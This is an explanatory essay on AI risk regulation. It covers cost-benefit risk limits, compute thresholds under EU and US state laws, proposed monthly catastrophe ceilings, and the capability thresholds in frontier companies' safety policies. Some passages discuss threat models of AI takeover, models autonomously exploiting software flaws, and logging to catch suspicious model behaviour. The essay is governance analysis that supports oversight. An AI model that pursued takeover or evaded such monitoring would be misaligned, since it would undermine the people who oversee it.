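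British nuclear regulation sets two limits on the yearly risk of death, one in 10,000 and one in a million. When the risk falls between them, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The principle comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and regulators of ships and spacecraft now use it too.

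Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-50,000 risk of death a year, and a filter would halve that risk. The filter would prevent one death a century on average, which is worth $100,000 a year at $10 million a life. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a filter that cost $150,000 a year. ALARP would probably require it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. If the risk were above the upper limit, the operator would have to reduce it whatever the cost. So the British system combines a cap with a cost-benefit test weighted towards safety. Critics call ALARP vague and say it makes firms too cautious and stifles innovation.

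Many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear rule, which allows a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident with ten deaths, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. Counting every death equally would cut it only tenfold, so the rule gives extra weight to deaths in large accidents.

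For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for certain Swiss installations and tunnels. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries rather than calculating them. Shipping regulators did calculate theirs, but they took their ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation and measured the benefits by company revenue. Measuring AI's benefits by revenue would leave out most of the value of a scientific discovery. The older industries are therefore useful models for applying a risk threshold, but they offer little help in choosing the number.

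### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies and regulators to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold requires a risk model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm.

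Suppose a regulator decides that no AI model may add more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If five groups a year attempt such an attack, a model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 50,000. If safeguards keep 95% of groups from getting any useful help, the limit for the rest rises to one in 2,500. The regulator should then set the capability threshold at the level of biological skill that would raise a group's chance by that much. But if 50 groups are trying, the limit with the same safeguards falls to one in 25,000, and no test could distinguish an increase of that size from one in 2,500.

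Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a strict rule. A company might keep a capability threshold even after finding that it allows more risk than the risk threshold does, because the capability brings large benefits or the risk estimate looks wrong. A company that exceeds a risk threshold could instead be required to tell its board or the regulator, or to run further tests.

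Even a rough risk threshold has advantages. It lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently, whereas separate capability thresholds for biology and hacking may allow very different levels of risk. Companies have to decide what risk is acceptable before they know the result for a model they want to sell, but they remain free to find cheaper ways of reducing the risk. A risk threshold also accounts for how likely harm is. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and a threshold set that way may be too strict if few people would ever misuse the ability.

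Koessler and colleagues also list unreliable estimates as the main objection. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies understand their models while governments have the intelligence about terrorists. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates, or have separate experts each assess a single step towards an attack, so that no one person controls the result. To the objection that a general-purpose model has countless effects its developer cannot foresee, Koessler and colleagues answer that the law already limits which consequences people are responsible for, and that a threshold could cover only direct harms from single large events. To the objection that people disagree about how to value lives and future generations, they reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

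These replies make a persuasive case for publishing a risk threshold, but the freedom to override it is a weakness. A company under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe that an inconvenient estimate is unreliable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to define thresholds, and it would make sense to let regulators decide overrides too.

The choice of baseline can also weaken a risk threshold. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, the natural measure is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers measure it against different baselines, including human performance. Suppose each model may raise the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, and each developer includes its rivals' models in the baseline. Twenty developers could each add 0.05 points and comply, yet together raise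 the risk by one point.

### Proposed risk limits since 2025

Several recent proposals would limit the probability of harm directly instead of relying on capability thresholds. People disagree about who should set such limits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports that the 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that they favoured several types of threshold, each with its own purpose.

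The most specific number comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group, whose *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that each frontier company might have to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% a month. Regulators would measure this risk with a weighted average of estimates from outside assessors who have the same access as employees. The group arrived at 1% by assuming that the most dangerous period of AI development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development went at full speed, and that regulation could cut this to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Like the 2°C limit on global warming, the 1% limit therefore reflects a judgment about what is achievable.

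Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for a year would together create a 30% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project itself calls the 1% threshold enormously high compared with aviation's. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14,000 times aviation's hourly limit, and the outcome would be far worse. The group also expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and warns that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. The group would start with simpler rules, such as requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and for safety research.

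The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that AI systems make the estimates. They would read every frontier company's code and research notes and forecast the probability of events such as a biological disaster one, three, six and twelve months ahead. A high forecast would trigger regulation before anyone had demonstrated the dangerous ability. This would be quicker than assembling a panel, and comparing forecasts from several independent systems might expose a bad estimate. But a forecaster's accuracy can be tested only on events that happen fairly often, and a good record on those would be weak evidence that it can accurately forecast disasters that have never happened.

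Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what a monthly risk limit would achieve, using the AI Futures Project's judgements as inputs. Gan compares the choice of rule to Weitzman's. A risk ceiling fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, while fixed shares of compute do the opposite. The length of the ceiling's delay depends on how much protection safety research produces, which is unknown. The ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research produces half as much protection as Gan assumes, and by 52 months if it produces a quarter as much. In the same model, minimum shares of compute like the AI Futures Project's, adjusted to use up exactly a year, delay development by 12 months however productive safety research is. But if safety research achieves nothing, they raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living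 with dangerous models.

A government might promise both a ceiling and a maximum delay of a year. Gan calculates that the government could not keep both promises under any rule if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed. If it were at least 69% as productive, a company could meet both limits by working only on safety for the first year, but customers would receive 13% less value over five years.

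The ceiling in this scenario is about 5% a month, and development could last 30 months. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling throughout would run a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% it would run at full speed with no ceiling. Gan's simulated policies have risks of only 2% to 9% because they stay well below the ceiling for most of the period. A limit on total risk over the whole period would directly rule out the 77% case, though assessors would still have to estimate the risk.

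## Compute thresholds for AI models

A limit on the monthly probability of catastrophe requires an estimate that nobody can yet make reliably. The frontier AI laws passed so far use training compute instead, because a developer can calculate it from a few known numbers before training begins.

### Estimating training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that works for many large language models:

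C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula overestimates compute for models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

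A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a training compute of 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 37% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens has a training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR gives about the same figure for Meta's Llama 3 405B, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

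A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. For example, 200,000 hours on one chip with a top speed of 300 trillion operations a second, running at half speed, comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Chips rarely run at full speed, so reaching the EU threshold in a week would in practice take about 105,000 A100s, rather than the 53,000 needed at full speed.

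Under the guidelines, developers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If they privately generate 100 examples as training data and keep the best ten, they should count the compute used to generate all 100. They can leave out compute used for safety tests, for experiments that only informed their researchers, and for training a larger model from which a smaller one learned.

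The Commission accepts estimates that are within 30% of the true figure. Even with an error that large, the two models above would stay on the same sides of the threshold, since the first used at most 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the second at least 2.7 × 10^25. But a model reported at 8 × 10^24 might have used slightly more than the threshold of 10^25. This imprecision matters little as long as crossing the threshold only starts duties such as testing and reporting.

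### The rules in December 2026

In this table, a large company is one whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for models that generate language, images or video | 10^23 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | The Commission, by revising the guidelines |
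| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days, with the strictest duties for large companies only | The legislature; the law requires a yearly reassessment |
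| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | A basic report on each new model and incident reports within 72 hours; large companies must also register, publish a safety framework and report on risks from internal use | The legislature; a state office can recommend changes |
| US federal law | None | No binding duties | Congress |

The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. EU legislators changed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

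The EU can also adjust for individual models. A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can present evidence that it falls short of the most advanced models. The developer must not rely on safeguards it has added, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below 10^25 if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows neither adjustment. It exempts academic research at accredited universities, but it does not exempt a company's model for being weak.

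Illinois has also adopted the 10^26 threshold. Its law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The EU's penalties are much heavier than New York's. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe the EU $600 million. New York's attorney general could seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

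As of December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states acting without one. The Frontier Act would apply to developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws stand instead of overriding them (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

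The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order, and finds no strong technical basis for either 10^25 or 10^26. California, New York and Illinois nevertheless kept the number. A Utah bill also kept it, but failed this year after the White House called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

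The 10^26 threshold has become a focal point, like 2°C in climate policy. A shared figure saves companies from checking separately in each state whether they are covered, but its adoption by several states is no evidence that danger begins near 10^26. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 is also too important to settle by convention. Llama 3 405B falls between them, so it is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in New York.

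### Why start with compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before a model is trained. Companies plan large training runs in advance and reserve the chips, so the EU expects them to estimate a model's compute before the main run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. Officials can then ask about safeguards while the developer can still change its plans. A threshold based on the number of users would apply only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

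Large training runs are also hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that they need specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and that governments can restrict access to the chips. But governments rely on the figures developers report, and none has an independent technical way to check them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This is persuasive for a model far above the threshold, but less so for one just above it, because a few favourable assumptions could bring the company's estimate below the threshold.

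Compute thresholds also spare small firms the cost of testing. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulators should look at a model's actual risks instead of its cost and compute. Transformer's defence of compute thresholds, published a month later, argues that measuring the risks of every new model would take thousands of evaluations, most of them on models that could not plausibly do serious harm. At $5 million each, testing 1,000 models would cost $5 billion, while testing only the 30 largest would cost $150 million. Start-ups would find the expense of testing every model hardest to bear.

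This saving is worthwhile only if the models below the threshold are very safe. Suppose a dangerous model could enable a $1 trillion cyberattack and a $5 million test would reliably prevent it. The test would be worthwhile for any model with more than a 1-in-200,000 chance of enabling the attack. When Transformer made its argument in 2024, there was good reason to think that smaller models were that safe, because even the largest helped would-be attackers little more than a search engine did. Once the largest models have a dangerous ability, there is much less reason to assume that smaller ones will not soon have it.

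### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and abilities. Its guidelines give the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models but can only forecast weather. They also list a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that falls below the threshold and one with 600 million that exceeds it, because the smaller model was trained on 11 times as much text. The AI Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a lot of training data are general-purpose, which would probably include the larger model. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions for such cases.

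A more serious problem is that training compute leaves out abilities that a model gains after training. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a model can do more when its users give it more computing power for each task or connect it to software that lets it act over many steps. No existing compute threshold accounts for these gains. Ansari cites several critics of compute thresholds, including Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable. Ansari concludes that the thresholds are useful for initial screening but not enough by themselves.

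In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model after its release takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a new model needs to cross the EU threshold. The rule sensibly exempts a hospital that adapts a model to its own records. But much smaller modifications can remove a model's built-in safeguards, so the rule will miss some of the changes that matter most.

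### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, then after two years 10^25 FLOP will achieve what took 8 × 10^25 before. A model could then match the Llama model's ability with 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. The 8 × 10^25 figure depends heavily on the halving rate. It would fall to 4 × 10^25 if halving took a year and rise to 1.6 × 10^26 if it took six months.

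Meanwhile, the compute used in frontier training runs doubles about every six months, according to Ansari's paper on hardware. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers even more models, since with a six-month doubling time the largest training runs would have passed it about 20 months before they reached 10^26.

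A fixed threshold therefore becomes both more over-inclusive, because it catches a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier, and more under-inclusive, because it misses a growing number that have abilities only frontier models used to have. Changing the number can fix only one of these problems. The table assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every six months and that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight. It shows how a threshold of 10^25 would have to change to keep up with the largest training runs, and how it would have to change to keep catching the same ability.

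| Time from now | Keeping up with the largest runs | Catching the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 4 years | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

After two years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 128. Whether the regulator raises or lowers the threshold should depend on what testers find. If the largest models prove harmless, the regulator can raise it, because smaller models that catch up later will mostly have abilities that testers have already examined. Transformer recommends this, but leaves open what to do in the long run about dangerous abilities that spread to smaller models.

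If the largest models have a dangerous ability, the same reasoning supports lowering the threshold for that danger. But the threshold cannot keep falling for long. After four years the threshold in the right-hand column is close to 10^23, where the EU begins to treat models as general-purpose. A regulator would then have to supervise universities and very small companies, and would probably protect people better by strengthening whatever the models could be used to attack.

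### Revising the number

The EU has the easiest procedure for revising its threshold, but no fixed timetable. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, according to Ansari. The Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is unfortunate because clear criteria matter most for dangerous models below the threshold, and raising the threshold would leave more models below it.

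Compute thresholds also need frequent revision. If frontier compute doubles every six months, a threshold meant to track the frontier is out of date by a factor of four after one year and by a factor of 64 after three. New York's state office need not publish its first recommendations until 2028, and the legislature would still have to act on them. The draft federal bill of June 2026 instead had its transparency and audit rules expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, Broadband Breakfast reported. Such a deadline forces legislators to reconsider the rules, but if they cannot agree, the protections lapse even if the danger remains.

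It would be better for an agency to publish the threshold every year with its reasons. It could raise the threshold when tests of larger models found nothing dangerous, and keep or lower it when they found a danger. This would cover fewer harmless models without automatically exempting those whose abilities had already caused concern.

### Defining the frontier by comparison

A law can avoid most revisions by defining frontier models relative to the best ones available, as *Frontier AI Auditing* does. The EU AI Act already does this by reserving its heavier duties for models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Commission doesn't consider a fixed level of ability. Models above the 10^25 threshold are only presumed to meet this definition. As the best models improve, more developers with models above the threshold should be able to show that their models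 no longer meet the definition.

Relative definitions keep over-inclusion low, since only a few companies are near the frontier at any time. But they become more under-inclusive as AI improves, because older dangerous models drop out of the definition without becoming safer. They are also less predictable, because a developer's duties depend on what its rivals release while its own model is still training.

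Maldonado wants Congress to have the government's AI testing centre write and regularly update a definition based on the abilities most relevant to catastrophic risk. This would solve the problem of the older dangerous model if the centre did not drop an ability from the definition just because it had become common. Industry would help write the definition, so the centre would also need enough expertise of its own to reject one that was merely convenient for industry.

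### Spending and company size

Legislators have also tried thresholds based on money. New York's law originally set a threshold of at least $100 million in compute costs as well as 10^26 FLOP, and it also covered smaller models that had learned from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost threshold and the provision on smaller models to match California's wording.

A spending threshold exempts cheap projects without anyone having to count operations, and it allows more compute as chips get cheaper, which reduces over-inclusion. But better methods and better chips both lower the cost of developing a dangerous ability, so models with that ability fall below a spending threshold sooner than they would fall below a compute threshold. Transformer argues that spending and user numbers are also less closely related to a model's abilities than compute is.

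The $500 million revenue test reduces the burden further. In New York, a company with little revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or assess catastrophic risks. This gap is strange in a law about catastrophe, because a company can raise billions of dollars for training long before it has customers.

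Company-based rules can also widen coverage. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine a company's practices as a whole, including its security and its internal use of AI, because a model can do harm without being released. A law could similarly use one large training run to identify a company and cover all its general-purpose models, including small ones derived from the large model.

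To compare these rules with invented figures, suppose that developers release 200 general-purpose models in a year, ten of them dangerous. Thirty models exceed 10^26 FLOP, including seven of the dangerous ones. Large companies release 25 of those 30, including six of the seven dangerous ones. Another 70 models, two of them dangerous, fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The companies with a model above 10^26 FLOP also release 50 smaller models, two of them dangerous.

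| Who has to test | Harmless models tested | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer, for models above 10^26 | 23 | 3 |
| Large companies only, for models above 10^26 | 19 | 4 |
| Any developer, for models above 10^25 | 91 | 1 |
| Companies with a model above 10^26, for all their models | 71 | 1 |

At $5 million a test, the revenue condition saves $25 million but misses one more dangerous model. If each dangerous model has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion attack that testing would prevent, missing one costs $2 billion on average, far more than the condition saves. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 costs another $350 million in tests and catches two more dangerous models, which is easily worthwhile. Covering all of a company's models catches as many for $100 million less, but only because the example assumes that the dangerous small models come from companies that also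 train large ones.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 is worthwhile only if the consequences of crossing it cost little. If crossing it meant losing $1 billion in benefits from each harmless model, the change would cost $68 billion to avoid $4 billion in expected damage.

### Adding evaluations

The most promising fix is to use compute only as an initial filter for testing, as Heim and Koessler and Transformer both recommend. Including too many models then does little damage, because a harmless model that crosses the threshold passes its tests and goes on sale. A lower threshold is also easier to justify under this approach, so regulators can test some of the models that would otherwise fall below the threshold because of efficiency gains.

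A compute threshold misses dangerous models that fall below it, so officials also need the power to require tests when they have evidence of a dangerous ability, such as results from outside researchers or a sharp rise in a small model's scores. The European Commission's power to designate models comes closest to this. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model, so it doesn't have to discover every case itself.

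Some abilities appear only when people use a model, so regulators should impose duties on the companies that run it. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI use, and found that 15 rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. But the methods work mainly when the provider cooperates, and none would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting the FLOP in a training run. A regulator could reasonably limit this monitoring to models that have already failed a test.

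## Capability thresholds for AI models

Using compute to decide which models to test leaves open how to respond to the results. Capability thresholds set that response in advance, and the most detailed examples are in leading AI companies' own safety policies. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached one of their most serious thresholds, so there is now some evidence of how these thresholds work in practice.

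### From a harm to a rule

People who set capability thresholds usually work backwards from a harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main ways a model could foreseeably cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so.

Suppose the harm is a cyberattack that closes a country's hospitals. The attackers would have to find unknown flaws in well-defended software and exploit them, so the threshold might be the ability to do both without human help. Testers can't test a model on real hospitals, so they build 20 copies of hospital networks and count how many it breaks into. The regulator then decides how many break-ins are too many and what happens to a model that reaches that number. For example, a model that breaks into even one of the 20 may not go on sale until its developer adds safeguards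 that outside testers cannot get past.

A model that breaks into none of 20 test networks may still be dangerous. A model that could break into 14% of such networks would have a 5% chance of failing on all 20, so the testers can only be fairly sure that the success rate is below 14%. If the model failed on all of 300 networks, they could be equally sure that the rate is below 1%. But 1% may be too high if attackers can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The pass mark therefore has to allow for how many times an attacker could try.

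The regulator also needs a safety margin, since developers keep improving their models between tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's original policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. If Anthropic tested again after every fourfold increase, a model that had only just passed would still be below the dangerous level at the next test. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because testing methods were not good enough to determine how large the margin should be. Google DeepMind (2025) gets a margin by applying some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

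### Automated AI research in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track whether AI can do AI research. Faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner and leave people less time to prepare.

Anthropic's policy has two ways to cross this threshold. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at double the normal pace. Automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of this change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, double the pace means two normal years of growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

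Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to several measures. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. These measures don't require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, although a separate part of the policy can require a delay.

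In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "AI self-improvement". A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

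Google DeepMind has critical levels for AI research too. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a model that reaches one needs a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body has to approve it before general release. The company recommends particularly high security for models at these levels, because a thief who copied such a model could remove most of its safeguards.

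The three companies therefore respond differently to similar abilities, and they don't all watch for the same dangers. None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy is specifically for cyberattacks. Yet concern about models that find and exploit software flaws, especially Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, motivated the US government's order of June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. A regulator could at least make every company track the same list of dangers.

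### Deciding whether a model has crossed

Some tests can show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing a virus, it probably can't help anyone make a weapon. But a model that answers them all might still be useless in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty is practical. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick biological tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The test results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out. The trial's results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

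Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task on its own but succeed with better software tools or more time. Anthropic's early policy told testers to use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities. The company later replaced this with a general duty to match the effort that real attackers might make. The new wording is closer to what matters but harder to check, because someone has to guess what attackers would do.

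OpenAI faced this uncertainty when it tested a model called Astra. In August 2026, it said early results were so strong that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet tighter security rules, without waiting for a firm answer. On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. "With the right tools and access", Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

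When a company cannot rule out that its model has a dangerous ability, a mild response, such as a month of tighter security, is sensible. The same trigger would be a poor basis for a permanent ban, because testers may never be able to rule out the ability in a very capable model.

Tests also become too easy. When a model can do nearly every task in a test, the results set a lower limit on its ability but hardly any upper limit. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and said that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

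The tests may also exaggerate what models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check, whereas real work is messy. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where models handle much shorter tasks than METR's results suggest. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a measure of useful work. The argument applies less to cyberattacks, because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded.

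All of these problems came up in 2026 when Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed its own threshold for automated research. In August it reported that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated from the company's own figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

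METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on the company's own index of test results had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

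If the errors in the 1.9 estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. To be 95% sure of acting before the true figure reached two, Anthropic would have had to act once its estimate reached about 1.5. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was already at least 1.5 when Anthropic published the system card (safety report) for its Opus 5.5 model some weeks earlier. A threshold of two with no margin for error is therefore likely to produce a late warning or an argument over the estimate's second decimal place.

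On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the model itself had not met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research. He also explains that a threshold should allow for expectations because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because the company had METR remove them from the published assessment.

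The two statements also make it unclear which duties now apply. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold as a company but none of its models has, it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. A legislature that copied this threshold would need to specify whether the duties are triggered by a model's capabilities or by the company's rate of progress.

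### The 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy used to contain a much stronger promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. If a model reached a certain capability, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards before going further. Anthropic defined the early sets in detail and left the later ones largely undefined until it knew more.

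Version 3, published in February 2026, removed this general promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if its rivals don't. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

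Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a convincing case for their safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Both conditions are hard to meet, because a company can rarely be sure what its competitors are about to develop, and the second commitment no longer applies if even one competitor with such a model lacks a convincing safety case.

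Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. Politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so the federal safety rules it had hoped for had not arrived. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at later thresholds. It cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

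Critics saw version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that dropping them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another, though he gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance. In a second post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic doesn't follow the rules it recommends to others, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

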